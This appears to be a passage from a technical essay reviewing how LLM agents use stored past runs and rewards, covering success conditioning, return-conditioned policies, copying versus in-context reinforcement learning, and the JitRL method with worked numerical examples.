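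Russo illustrates this with 100 slot machines that pay between 0 and 1. One special machine pays 0.9 on average, and its payouts are rarely far from that. The other 99 pay 0.5 on average, but their payouts are usually close to 0 or 1. The agent starts by playing all of them equally. The table shows the result of one round, calculated as if all 99 had the same typical spread.

| What counts as a success | Special machine succeeds | Each other machine succeeds | New share of plays for the special machine |
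|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful labels | 90% | 50% | 1.8% |
| Score above 0.8 | 92% | 30% | 3.0% |
| Score above 0.99 | 1.5% | 6.4% | 0.2% |

The special machine started with 1% of the plays. Its share triples with a threshold of 0.8, a larger increase than the faithful labels produce, but falls by three quarters with a threshold of 0.99, because a payout that high is more likely to come from an erratic machine than from a reliably good one.

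This is a serious problem for a best-run buffer, because its threshold can only rise. Even if the threshold starts out sensible, it can become extreme just because the agent has made many attempts. The shoe purchase doesn't have this problem because no run can score above 1, so once the buffer is full of successes, the harness only has to break ties.

Earlier critics had found the same weakness in return-conditioned policies. These models learn to predict an agent's next action from the situation and the return that followed, and are then used to predict the action that goes with a high return. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, tested them in a game with three options. One always pays 1. Another pays 1 half the time but loses 2.5 on average, and the third is also a losing gamble. In the training data, a third of the runs that ended with exactly 1 came from the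 second option. A model given a target return of 1 therefore gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17, and more data doesn't help. A best-run buffer could do even worse, because if either gamble ever paid more than 1, the buffer would rank that win above every safe choice.

Paster and colleagues proved that conditioning on an outcome works reliably exactly when knowing that a run reached the outcome gives no extra information about how the environment responded to the agent's actions. A high return usually fails this test in a random environment, because it is a sign that chance events went well. The researchers instead group runs by behaviour, so that the groups carry no information about luck, and condition on each group's average return. In a simplified version of the number puzzle 2048, where new tiles appear at random, an agent conditioned on the return won about 57% of games,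 and one conditioned on the group average won 81%.

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, asked when such a policy comes close to the best possible one. They found that the environment must be almost deterministic, and that enough of the runs must already reach the target return. If the environment departs from its usual response with probability ε at each step, a share α of runs reaches the target, and a run has H steps, the shortfall is at most

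ε × (1/α + 3) × H²

With 40 steps, one surprise per thousand steps (ε = 0.001) and 10% of runs on target (α = 0.1), the bound allows a shortfall of about 21 out of a maximum return of 40. This is also a worst case, but the bound's dependence on ε and α provably cannot be much improved.

Their critique is compatible with Russo's guarantee because the critique compares the agent's success rate with the best achievable rate, while the guarantee compares it with the starting rate. In one of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' counterexamples, with ε set to 0.1, a good option succeeds 90% of the time and a bad one 10% of the time, and the agent starts out choosing the good one only 10% of the time. Success conditioning makes the agent choose the good option 50% of the time, which raises its success rate from 18% to 50%. Brandfonbrener and colleagues count this as a failure because the agent could succeed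 90% of the time, but by Russo's standard it is a large improvement. Improvement is the more relevant standard for a best-run buffer, which keeps running as the agent works, provided that the rounds continue.

Another of their examples is harder to answer because its environment has no randomness. The agent first chooses between two paths. Each correct step earns a reward of 1 on the better path and 0.5 on the worse one, but the agent has so far made the correct step only 10% of the time on the better path and 50% of the time on the worse one. Good runs therefore come mostly from the worse path. Only a return above H/2 proves that a run took the better path, and the chance of such a run is at most 1 in 10^(H/2), or 1 in 10^20 for 40 steps.

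Methods that estimate a value for each step avoid this problem, because each good step has to appear in some run, but they don't all have to appear in the same one. These methods can also join the good half of one run to the good half of another, which imitation of whole runs cannot do in general. For example, one attempt at the shoe purchase might find the right pair but fail at the checkout, while another picks the wrong pair but checks out correctly. Both score 0, so a best-run buffer that already holds successes will keep neither.

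Brandfonbrener and colleagues also analysed imitating only the top few percent of runs, ranked by return, which is the method most similar to a best-run buffer. It has much the same limits as return conditioning, and it also discards whatever could have been learned from the low-scoring runs.

### A handful of records

Even with a perfect definition of success, a buffer is a small sample. In the four-choice example, each irrelevant choice is split 50/50 among the successes, but a buffer with h records may not show this. The chance that all h happen to contain the same option is

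2 × (1/2)^h = 2^(1−h)

With three records, each irrelevant choice has a 25% chance of being the same in every record, and the chance that this happens to at least one of the three irrelevant choices is 1 − 0.75³, or 58%. With five records, the chance that it happens to at least one is 18%.

The decisive choice may look less consistent than the irrelevant ones. Each success contains the better option with probability 0.8, so all three records contain it only 51% of the time. In about 28% of three-record buffers, at least one irrelevant choice is unanimous and the decisive one is split. A reader who looked for what the successes had in common would then pick out the wrong step. In 10% of all three-record buffers, most of the records contain the worse option at the decisive choice.

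Longer runs are more likely to contain coincidental patterns. If 39 of the 40 steps in the shoe purchase were irrelevant choices between two options, a buffer of five successes would have a 92% chance of showing at least one false pattern, and would show two or three on average. With ten records, the chance falls to 7%, but ten full records of a 40-step run take up a lot of space in a prompt. Real steps also usually have more than two options.

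These calculations treat the records as independent, which they are only at the start. Once the buffer is in the prompt, it influences the runs that supply the next records, so a feature that is common in the buffer by chance can become more common. Biologists call a similar effect in small populations genetic drift. In *Sharp Bounds for Genetic Drift in EDAs*, Doerr and Zheng (2019) studied search programs that keep the best μ candidates in each round and generate new ones with the same mix of features. They proved that a feature with two options and no effect on the score becomes fixed on one option by chance after a number of rounds proportional to μ. A best-run buffer replaces its records one by one, and a language model does not reproduce their mix exactly, so the rate will differ, but a buffer of five still gives little protection against drift.

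A habit fixed in this way is harmless while the choice doesn't affect the outcome, but it may do serious harm if the shop later changes and the option the agent dropped becomes the right one.

### Lucky records

The other difference from the ideal is the bias towards lucky scores. Suppose that option A scores 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 2. After 20 tries, its best score will be about 13.7. Option B is better, with an average of 11 and the same standard deviation, but a single try of B beats 13.7 only about 9% of the time. The agent would have to try B about 12 times, on average, before B had the best score. The problem grows with more tries of A. After 100 tries, A's best score will be about 15, and a single try of B beats that about 2% of the time.

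Reinforcement-learning researchers met this problem in episodic control. In *Model-Free Episodic Control*, Blundell, Uria and colleagues (2016) built an agent that stores the highest return it has obtained from each action in each situation. They warn that this number can never fall, which makes the agent strongly risk-seeking in a random environment. But in all five of the Atari games they tried, it learned faster at first than agents that trained neural networks to estimate average returns, although some of those overtook it later in two of the games.

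The same bias appears when language models improve their own instructions. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had Qwen models repeatedly rewrite the instructions for a task, keeping a new version if it scored better on a small set of test questions. With 16 questions, the final reported score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than the accuracy on new questions. With 256, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

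Hu and Tang suspect that a lucky score also blocks later improvements, as option A's record blocks option B. They call this lock-in, but their evidence is indirect. They tried several stricter rules for accepting a new version, including one that retests the winner on separate questions, and none reliably beat the simple rule over a whole series of rewrites. Most later rewrites were harmful, so a record that is too hard to beat may have kept out more bad versions than good ones. An agent whose new attempts are often better than its old ones would lose more from lock-in.

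Averaging removes most of the bias. If the program stores A's average over 20 tries, the number to beat is about 10, and one try of B exceeds it 69% of the time. The tax planner's buffer ranks its records by a running average of welfare, which has this effect and may have been chosen for that reason. But a single try is still a poor test of a new option. Option C, which averages only 9, would beat A's average on its first try 31% of the time.

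*Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (2023) describes this problem in evolutionary search programs that keep an archive of their best solutions. It proposes testing each new solution about as many times as the typical solution already in the archive. With 20 tries each, B would come out ahead of A 94% of the time.

Repeated tests are practical when a score is easy to obtain and the same action can be tried again. A tax schedule is only seven numbers, and the simulated economy can run under it for as long as necessary. But a shoe purchase takes 40 calls to the model, and two attempts rarely contain the same steps in the same order, so a harness would first need a rule for which runs count as repeats of one another.

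### When copying the whole run is enough

None of these difficulties arises if the task always starts the same way and the same actions always have the same results. The agent can then succeed by repeating a single successful run. If the shop, its stock and the order never change, an agent that repeats all 40 steps, including the visit to the history page, will buy the right shoes again without needing to know which step mattered. A high score cannot be a fluke either, because the same actions will earn it every time.

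In a deterministic game, where the same actions always produce the same result, a fixed sequence of actions can outscore a learning agent. Researchers have long used Atari games to test learning programs, and the original test software was deterministic. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) tested the Brute, a program that searches for a good fixed sequence of actions without using the screen. In Asterix, the Brute averaged 6,909 points, while DQN, a well-known learning agent based on a neural network, averaged 3,501. In Beam Rider, DQN averaged 4,687 and the Brute 1,132. In an earlier comparison with different rules, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

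The Brute failed once the researchers added small random disturbances. The standard disturbance is now "sticky actions", which *First return, then explore* (2020) describes as a 25% chance at each step that the game repeats the agent's previous action instead of the one it just chose. A fixed sequence soon goes wrong because its actions don't change in response to what happens in the game.

For a language model, some of the randomness comes from the model itself. If it copies each step of a 40-step record correctly 99% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake, it will finish only 67% of its attempts. A harness could avoid this by replaying the recorded clicks without the model. The model becomes useful when the situation differs a little from the record, such as when the right size is out of stock or a button has moved. To decide which parts of the old run to keep, it then needs some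 idea of which steps earned the reward.

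## Does the model learn from the reward or copy the run?

According to the second premise, a model with high-scoring runs in its prompt repeats the decisions that mattered in them. The model might use the scores to work out which actions go with high rewards, and then favor those actions. Researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning. The model's weights stay frozen, but it improves over repeated attempts because its prompt contains the earlier attempts and their rewards. Or the model might mostly ignore the scores and produce more of whatever its prompt contains.

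When the buffer is full of good runs, a model can improve either by learning from the reward or by copying the runs, so improvement alone isn't enough to determine which it is doing. Experiments can distinguish the two by changing the scores while keeping the runs the same.

### The case for learning from the reward

*Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that the model learns from the reward. Its harness adds every attempt and its reward to the prompt, then has the same model try again. Unlike a best-run buffer, it never sorts or drops attempts, so the failures stay in the prompt. In one version, the harness alternates between instructions to give an answer unlike all the earlier ones and instructions to give one that will score higher. In another, the instruction lets the model choose between the two.

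Two of the tests were Game of 24 and ScienceWorld. In Game of 24, GPT-4.1 had to combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. In ScienceWorld, a text game with a maximum score of 100, the smaller GPT-4.1 mini had to carry out simple science experiments. The table shows the best result reached on each problem by the end of the test, averaged over all problems.

| Method | Game of 24 | ScienceWorld |
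|---|---|---|
| Past attempts with rewards, alternating instructions | 90% | 88 |
| Past attempts with rewards, model chooses | 84% | 87 |
| Self-Refine (the model criticizes its answer and revises it) | 47% | 83 |
| Best-of-N (independent attempts, keeping the best) | 49% | 75 |
| Reflexion (the model writes notes on what went wrong) | 44% | 74 |

The lead in Game of 24 is large, especially since best-of-N used a checker that could identify correct answers. The other methods relied on GPT-4.1's evaluations of its own work.

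But those judgments came step by step. In one printed attempt with the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13, the model computed 9 + 10 = 19, then 19 − 13 = 6, then 6 + 4 = 10. The grader gave each of the first two steps a 3, meaning 24 was still reachable, and the last step a 0. The next attempt only has to keep the first two steps and then multiply 6 by 4. ScienceWorld also gives points during the run. In a task about changing the state of water, one record shows 66 points for focusing on the water and 2 for turning on the stove. So in both games, much of the credit assignment is complete before the model reads the record.

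Other tests gave only one reward per attempt. In one, GPT-4.1 mini tried to write the abstracts of 30 scientific papers from their titles. The papers came out after its training ended. The reward was roughly the share of the real abstract's wording that the model reproduced. The best of 1,024 independent attempts scored 0.44, Self-Refine 0.45 and Reflexion 0.46, while the method with rewards reached 0.59 over 200 rounds. The model could not have remembered these abstracts, so Song and colleagues conclude that it learned from the reward. That seems the most likely explanation, although longer abstracts also tend to score higher on this measure, and attempts might get longer for other reasons. Each attempt is also a single piece of text, so the test is little evidence of whether the method can find the decisive step among 40.

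Song and colleagues tested removing the reward. Performance fell when they set every reward to zero, and it was clearly worse when they hid the rewards and only asked for different answers each time. They show these results in charts without exact figures, and neither test isolates the effect of the reward. Setting every reward to zero labels every attempt a failure rather than simply removing information, and the second test changed the instruction as well as the reward. Random or reversed rewards would have been a cleaner control, but the paper doesn't report testing either.

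Measurements of a model's attention give more direct evidence that it registers the scores. Song and colleagues took prompts for a creative-writing task and randomly changed the rewards in them to 1 or 10. In Qwen3-32B, they then examined 2,048 attention heads, the components that control how much each earlier word influences the next one. Attention to an attempt varied with its reward in 597 heads, compared with about 102 expected by chance. Of these 597, 249 attended more to high-scoring attempts and 348 more to low-scoring ones. These measurements don't show whether the model's answers improve as a result.

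### The case for imitation

There was already reason to doubt that the model learns from the reward. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) studied ordinary in-context learning from solved examples, such as film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", and replaced the correct labels with random ones. Accuracy fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points in nearly all of the 12 combinations of model and method, some of which used GPT-3, the largest model tested. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences usually lowered accuracy more, by 3 to 16 points. The examples apparently helped by showing what the inputs looked like, which answers were possible and how to lay them out.

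In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) suspected that rewards in stored runs work much like those labels. (Some indexes list the paper under an earlier title that begins *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement*.) They used ScienceWorld and two sets of programming problems, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, where the reward is the share of tests a program passes. Qwen-3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion weights, tried 40 tasks from each set, with 50 attempts at each programming task and 10 at each ScienceWorld task. The harness stored every attempt and put up to ten in the prompt, choosing at random when there were more.

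The researchers tested this memory with true rewards, reversed rewards (the best runs had the lowest scores), random rewards, and no rewards. All four versions beat the same model without a memory, by similar amounts. If the model were learning from the rewards, the reversed ones should have made it do worse than it did with no memory.

At the end, scores with true rewards were higher than with random ones by 0.028 on MBPP+ and 0.005 on HumanEval+, on a scale from 0 to 1. On ScienceWorld, where final scores ranged over about 80 points, they were lower by 0.76 points. None of these differences is statistically significant, but with 40 tasks per set, the experiment is too small to rule out a useful effect. On HumanEval+, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between true rewards and no rewards runs from −0.056 to 0.130, and many developers would find a gain of 0.13 useful.

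The memories in this experiment also held different runs, because each version of the prompt led to different attempts. Kwon and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which every version showed the same five runs and only the rewards differed. It covered six models and 30 problems from each programming set, for 360 pairs of task and model. The memory with true rewards did not help in 213 pairs. In 133 it helped, but random or reversed rewards did at least as well. True rewards beat both alternatives in only 14 pairs, or 3.9%.

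Counting this way exaggerates how little the rewards matter, because it treats a tie as evidence that they made no difference. True rewards came first among the three versions in only 14 of the 147 pairs that improved, or about 10%. If rewards made no difference and no two scores were ever equal, true rewards would have come first at least a third of the time. Ties must therefore have been common, probably because many problems are either easy or hopeless whatever the prompt contains. Such problems can't show whether rewards help, so the 14 is a poor guide to how much rewards help elsewhere.

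### How strongly a stored run attracts copies

A finer test measures how much the presence of one record changes the model's tendency to produce it again. Kwon and colleagues used a leave-one-out measure. They put ten programs in the prompt and computed how likely the model was to write one of them, program x. Then they took x out and computed the likelihood again:

ΔLOO(x) = log π(x | task, all ten records) − log π(x | task, the other nine)

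They averaged the result over the tokens in the program. If the average is zero, showing x has no effect on the model's chance of writing x. A value of 0.416 means that each token becomes about 1.5 times as likely, on average. These increases multiply, so a 100-token program becomes about 10¹⁸ times as likely, though its initial probability is tiny because there are so many ways to write a program.

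The researchers also had the model write new programs and counted how many had the same structure as a stored one. The table shows both measures for the lowest- and highest-scoring programs in the memory.

| Contents of the prompt | ΔLOO, worst run | ΔLOO, best run | Copies of worst run | Copies of best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | – | – | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Runs without rewards | 0.416 | 0.162 | 3.1% | 1.8% |
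| Runs with true rewards | 0.360 | 0.173 | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Runs with this run's reward reversed | 0.474 | 0.145 | 3.0% | 1.6% |

Showing the ten runs without rewards raised the share of new programs that matched any of them from 16.3% to 34.3%. Adding rewards always changed the model's output in the direction reinforcement learning predicts. Showing a run's true score made the model less likely to repeat the worst run and more likely to repeat the best one, and reversing the score undid both effects.

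Kwon and colleagues call the reward's effect small, about 14% of the effect of showing the run. They divide the largest change from adding a reward (0.474 − 0.416 = 0.058) by 0.416. Measured from the true reward to the reversed one, the change is 0.114, or 27%. This comparison is for the worst run, which a best-run buffer would discard. Showing the best run raised the rate of actual copies from 1.1% to 1.8%, and adding its high score raised the rate to 3.0%, so the score had a larger effect than the display. These percentages are small and have no error ranges, so I would not rely on them much, but they do not support the view that rewards hardly matter for good runs.

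The order of the records affected copying much more than the rewards did. When the researchers moved the best run to the end of the prompt, copies of it rose from 3.0% to 13.2%. (An appendix table gives 14.9% for the same test. That gap is wider than the largest effect of a reward on copying, 1.4 points, which suggests that none of these figures is very precise.) Moving the best run to the beginning gave 5.5%, and adding five extra copies of it to the prompt gave 22.8%. Moving the worst run to the end raised copies of it only from 2.5% to 3.2%. Perhaps its low score discouraged copying, or perhaps good programs are closer to what the model would write anyway. Reversing the scores and the order together could have distinguished these explanations, but Kwon and colleagues tested them separately.

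### Reward as a filter and reward as text

The harness can use a reward to choose and order the runs in a prompt, and the model can read the reward as a number beside each run. Kwon and colleagues mostly tested the effect of showing the number. A best-run buffer relies mainly on the selection, which would still work without scores in the prompt.

Suppose the agent has tried the shoe purchase ten times and succeeded three times. If the harness shows all ten runs with their scores, a model that ignores the scores and copies the runs will mostly copy failures. If the harness shows only the three successes, the same model will copy successes without seeing any scores. Filtering followed by copying is a rough form of success conditioning, so a best-run buffer can work even if the model only imitates. In that case, the harness does the reinforcement by choosing which runs the model copies.

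Song and colleagues make the same distinction when they describe OPRO, a search for better instructions, as closer to supervised learning than to reinforcement learning, because it shows the model only the 20 best instructions. By that standard, a best-run buffer isn't in-context reinforcement learning either. Filtering has also helped where models learned poorly from their failures. In *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024) had models learn to classify text from rewards instead of correct answers. According to Song and colleagues' summary, the models did badly unless the prompt encouraged exploration or the harness removed wrong answers from the prompt.

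Kwon and colleagues ran one direct test of the filter, on the two programming sets, by filling the prompt with the highest-scoring runs, the lowest-scoring runs or a random selection. This is close to the comparison that the tax planner's designers never made. The highest-scoring runs gave better results than the lowest-scoring ones, but their advantage over the random selection was within the variation between repeated experiments. The paper shows these results in a chart without exact figures.

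So choosing good runs seems to work better than choosing bad ones, but it is uncertain whether it works better than choosing at random. The comparison with random selection matters more, since nobody would choose bad runs on purpose. The test also used programming tasks, where each attempt is a single action, and the researchers did not repeat it on ScienceWorld, where a run has many steps.

The printed score is still useful when the model needs to compare records, as in the invented tax example. It also helped in OPRO, but the records there were single sentences, which are much easier to compare than runs of 40 steps. In the shoe purchase, the scores become useless once the buffer is full of successes, because every record then has a score of 1.

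### What shuffled runs imply about credit

If a model identifies the step that mattered by tracing cause and effect through a run, shuffling the steps should lower its reward. Kwon and colleagues shuffled all but the first and last actions of each ScienceWorld run, and shuffled the lines of programs. They also spliced together pieces of different runs, which usually produced code that failed to execute. The table shows the average reward with ten records in the prompt.

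| Records in the prompt | MBPP+ | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts at the same task | 0.250 | −32.5 |
| Attempts from the full loop with rewards | 0.245 | −42.2 |
| Loop attempts, shuffled | 0.243 | −38.6 |
| Loop attempts, spliced | 0.251 | −39.7 |
| Attempts at a different task | 0.122 | −43.0 |
| Random valid actions or code fragments | 0.102 | −68.2 |

(ScienceWorld scores can be negative because an agent can lose 100 points for a fatal mistake.) Shuffling and splicing made almost no difference. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the model relies on the surface form of the records and recognizes useful actions without tracking their order.

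The programming result is solid but limited. Attempts at the same problem clearly helped more than attempts at a different one, and broken code helped as much as working code. But a model that can write Python can also repair scrambled lines, and a whole program counts as one action, so there are no separate steps to credit.

ScienceWorld has separate steps, but the evidence from it is weaker than it looks. With unshuffled attempts in its prompt, the agent scored −42.2, hardly better than the −43.0 it scored with attempts at a different task. If the original attempts gave the model little help, shuffling them could not have removed much help. The agent was also poor at the tasks, with an average score far below zero, and had to name its next action immediately, without any explanation.

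Even so, the result counts against the claim that the model learns which steps earned the reward. The prompt gave the total return of each past run and told the model to imitate the better ones. This setup is very close to the credit-assignment problem that a best-run buffer is supposed to solve. The loop's own runs worked no better than independent attempts, and in the main experiment true rewards did no better than random ones.

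A model can also pick the right step because it already knows how such tasks work. A shuffled record of the shoe purchase still includes the size filter, and a competent model will use the filter because it knows what size filters do. The record reminds the model that the option exists, which may be enough for familiar tasks.

General knowledge fails when the outcomes are the only evidence of which steps mattered. Suppose the shop offers its sale price only to customers who have visited the history page, and the full price is over the limit. The visit is now necessary, but a model relying on general knowledge would skip it as a waste of time. A model that copied the whole run would succeed without knowing why. To identify the visit as the cause, the model would have to compare successful runs that include it with otherwise similar failures that don't, but a best-run buffer deletes the failures.

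### Larger models and clearer rewards

Kwon and colleagues tested small and mid-range models. The open ones had 4 to 9 billion parameters, and the others were GPT-5-nano, GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, whose makers do not publish their sizes. The copying and shuffling experiments used only Qwen-3.5-9B. No one seems to have published a reply yet or repeated the experiments on a much larger model.

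Model size could matter a lot, because it affected how models responded to labels in a prompt. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues, 2023) reversed the labels instead of randomizing them. This barely affected small models. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's larger models at the time, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it was mostly following the reversed labels. Larger models were also better at learning arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", which a model can't work out from general knowledge. Learning such labels resembles the problem of the history page, though the answer is one word instead of a long run.

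Newer small models respond to reversed labels too. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave Llama-3.1-8B eight examples per prompt and found that reversing their labels cut its average accuracy from 79.3% to 52.8%. This effect is much larger than the one Kwon and colleagues found for reversed rewards in models of similar size. One likely reason is that the model has to produce a label, while a reward only accompanies the stored run. The closest equivalent of the label is the run itself, so the comparison with Min and colleagues' random labels is looser than Kwon and colleagues suggest.

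*LLMs Are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2026) gave Google's Gemma 2 models a choice of ten buttons with different average rewards, along with a history of past presses in which one button appeared up to 100 times. The model with 2 billion weights chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, regardless of its rewards. The model with 27 billion weights did so only 14% of the time and mostly chose the button with the best reward so far. The larger model therefore copied less and used the rewards more, at least when each record contained only one button and one number.

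The wording of the reward may also matter. When Kwon and colleagues replaced the numbers in ScienceWorld with "failure", "partial failure", "partial success" and "success", reversed rewards did worse than true ones, which had not happened with numbers. In the programming test, however, words did not make the model more likely to copy the best run. Asking it to write a short thought before answering worked better, raising copies of the best run from 3.0% to 5.7% and lowering copies of the worst from 2.5% to 1.3%. Since many current agents reason at length before they act, they may use rewards better than the main results suggest. But GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini also reasoned before answering in the experiment with fixed runs, and true rewards came out clearly ahead in only 4 of their 120 pairs.

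Small models may also represent more of the information needed for credit assignment than their behaviour suggests. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked inside Qwen3-8B for a signal of whether its current attempt was going well. They used conversations in which an assistant guesses a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and receives +1 or −1. They compared the model's internal activity just before and just after the text that satisfied the rule, and found a pattern that also held for rules they had not used to find it. The pattern was stronger for correct code than for code with errors, and it dropped just before the model backtracked on a mathematics problem. When the researchers weakened the pattern, the model backtracked more often.

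This somewhat resembles a critic's running estimate of V, and PPO uses changes in such an estimate to credit individual actions. But the pattern tracks the model's confidence in what it is writing now. Jiang and colleagues did not test whether a model applies the same estimate to each step of an old run in its prompt, or uses it to decide which steps to repeat.

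## Storing a value for each step

A developer who doesn't trust a frozen model to find the decisive steps in an old run can have a program estimate how good each action was in its situation and store the estimates in memory. The program then uses them to guide the agent's next choice. The main example is Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning (JitRL), by Li and colleagues.

### How JitRL computes credit

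After each run, a second language model call, acting as a judge, scores every step. On web tasks the scores go from −3, for a step that was certainly harmful or useless, to +3, for one that certainly helped. A step gets 0 if it had no real effect or its effect is unclear. Before giving a score, the judge must describe what happened after the action and state how certain its assessment is.

The program then adds up the scores from each step onward:

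G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the judge's score for the step itself, r₁ the score for the next step, and so on. The program stores G in a triple with the situation and the action. Li and colleagues set the discount γ very low, at 0.1 for web tasks and 0.5 for text adventure games. At 0.1, a score two steps later counts for only 1% of its value. The formula carries little credit backwards, so nearly all the credit assignment happens when the judge reads the run. If the judge wrongly gives the size filter a 0, a correct order 28 steps later will add almost nothing to that step's G.

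When the agent next has to act, the program looks up as many as ten similar situations. On websites it compares page addresses, after removing details such as customer numbers, along with any earlier actions that still affect the page. It then takes three simple estimates:

- V(s) is the average G of all the retrieved triples.
- Q(s, a) is the average G of those in which the agent took action a.
- A(s, a) is Q(s, a) − V(s), as before.

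The model proposes three actions, and the program adds any others that appear in the retrieved triples. It divides the advantages by the largest one, ignoring signs, so that they all lie between −1 and 1. Finally, it changes the model's own score for each action:

z′(s, a) = z(s, a) + β · A(s, a)

The score z, called a logit, is the number a model converts into a probability. Adding 1 to an action's logit makes that action about 2.7 times as likely relative to the others. Some providers hide logits, so the program instead asks the model to rate its confidence in each action from 0 to 100 and converts the answers into scores.

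The update rule follows from a simple objective. Suppose we want a new policy π′ that has a high average advantage but stays close to the model's own policy π. In a single situation, we can maximize

Σₐ π′(a) A(a) − (1/β) Σₐ π′(a) log(π′(a) / π(a))

The second sum is the KL divergence, which grows as the new policy moves away from the old one. A larger β makes this penalty weaker. The probabilities must add up to 1, so at the maximum the derivative with respect to π′(a) has the same value for every action:

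A(a) − (1/β)(log π′(a) − log π(a)) = constant

Rearranging gives log π′(a) = log π(a) + βA(a) + another constant, or

π′(a) ∝ π(a) × exp(βA(a))

Since z equals log π up to a constant, adding βA to z solves the problem exactly. Success conditioning instead multiplies the old probability by 1 + A/V. In both cases, an action with zero probability stays at zero.

### One decision with four stored triples

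Suppose the agent is looking at the 300 search results again and the program retrieves four triples. In two of them, the agent set the size filter, once in a successful run and once in a run that failed later because the agent chose the wrong colour. G is 3 for both. In the third, the agent opened the history page, and G is 0. In the fourth, it ordered the first pair on the list, and G is −2.

V is therefore (3 + 3 + 0 − 2)/4 = 1. With β set to 1.5 and invented starting probabilities, the program makes these changes:

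| Action | Q | Advantage | Advantage after scaling | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the size filter | 3 | +2 | +0.67 | 40% | 84% |
| Open the history page | 0 | −1 | −0.33 | 20% | 9% |
| Order the first pair | −2 | −3 | −1.00 | 40% | 7% |

Two of the four triples came from failed runs, and both were useful. One confirmed that the filter helps, and the other made the agent much less likely to order the first pair.

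The history page became less likely even though its true advantage is about zero. Because the discount factor is so low, the visit gets almost no credit for the good steps that follow it, so JitRL tends to discourage harmless detours. This is usually desirable, but it would also discourage the visit in the shop where the history page unlocks the sale price, unless the judge identifies the connection.

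An action with no record, such as sorting by price, needs a separate rule. On web tasks, the program gives it a bonus 5% of the time by setting Q to V plus 5 divided by the number of retrieved triples, which would be 2.25 in this example. The rest of the time it sets Q to 0. In text games, where exploring matters more, the bonus applies 65% of the time. The effect of the zero depends on V, although Li and colleagues call it neutral. It makes an untried action look worse than average where the agent has done well and better than average where it has done badly. This seems a sensible way to explore.

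Li and colleagues prove that the estimates approach the true V, Q and A as the memory grows, assuming the stored returns are correct on average. In practice the returns are sums of a judge's scores, so a larger memory will remove random errors but not systematic ones.

### Results on websites and text games

Li and colleagues tested JitRL with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agent attempted each task in WebArena, a web-navigation benchmark, five times in a row and played each of three text adventure games 50 times. The table includes one of these games, Zork 1.

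| Method | WebArena, all five attempts | WebArena, fifth attempt | Zork 1, average score | Zork 1, last game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 35.63% | 36.30% | 8.5 | 10 |
| Prompt filled with past runs | 41.36% | 43.00% | 22.9 | 25 |
| JitRL | 46.98% | 51.35% | 53.0 | 69 |

The filled prompt resembles the best-run buffer but is cruder. It contains complete records of past runs, good or bad, and the harness drops the oldest when the prompt is full. A buffer that kept the best runs might have scored higher, but Li and colleagues didn't test one.

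JitRL's gain over the filled prompt varied a lot between WebArena sites. On the shopping site, JitRL succeeded in 41.67% of attempts and the filled prompt in 30.16%. On GitLab, a site for managing software projects, the rates were 40.78% and 39.31%.

In some cases the memory overrode a reasonable guess. Outcomes are the best evidence in these cases, because common sense suggests the wrong action. When the agent had to find customer reviews in a shop's administration site, the model preferred the "Catalog" menu, but the reviews were under "Marketing". JitRL lowered the score for Catalog from 0.90 to 0.40 and raised the score for Marketing from 0.70 to 1.40. In Zork 1, one room is so loud that the player can't pick up a platinum bar without first typing "echo". JitRL raised the score for that command from 0.30 to 1.50.

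On a smaller set of WebArena tasks, JitRL scored 40.88% and WebRL, a weight-training method, scored 46.06% when both used Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights. Both learned from a separate set of tasks and did no further learning during the test. The model scored 12.70% with neither method. Building JitRL's memory cost $200 in this test, and training WebRL cost about $9,900. The headline comparison is between JitRL's 60.00% with Gemini and WebRL's 46.06%, which isn't fair because WebRL used the older Llama model.

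Memory did better when practice was scarce. With a smaller Llama model and only five attempts at each test task to learn from, JitRL reached 32.97% and WebRL 27.27%. On Zork 1, with the same Qwen model for both, JitRL averaged 42.1 points and GRPO 16.2. Li and colleagues then tried other settings for GRPO, and the best averaged 40.7 points but took 3,200 games instead of 50.

### The same evidence as text or as score changes

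JitRL differs from a filled prompt in two ways: it computes credit, and it applies that credit directly to the action scores. To separate these, Li and colleagues built a version that retrieves the same evidence but puts it in the prompt for the model to read. They tested it on two WebArena sites, Admin (the shop's administration site) and a copy of Reddit. Their main results for the same sites make the comparison more informative:

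| What the agent gets from its past | Admin | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39.46% | 39.60% |
| Past runs in the prompt | 47.91% | 53.02% |
| JitRL's evidence in the prompt | 48.35% | 54.57% |
| JitRL's evidence as score changes | 52.31% | 57.64% |

Plain records of past runs give about two-thirds of JitRL's gain over an agent with no memory on Admin, and about three-quarters on Reddit. Putting the retrieved evidence in the prompt instead adds only 0.4 percentage points on Admin and 1.6 on Reddit. Applying the same evidence to the scores adds another 4.0 and 3.1 points.

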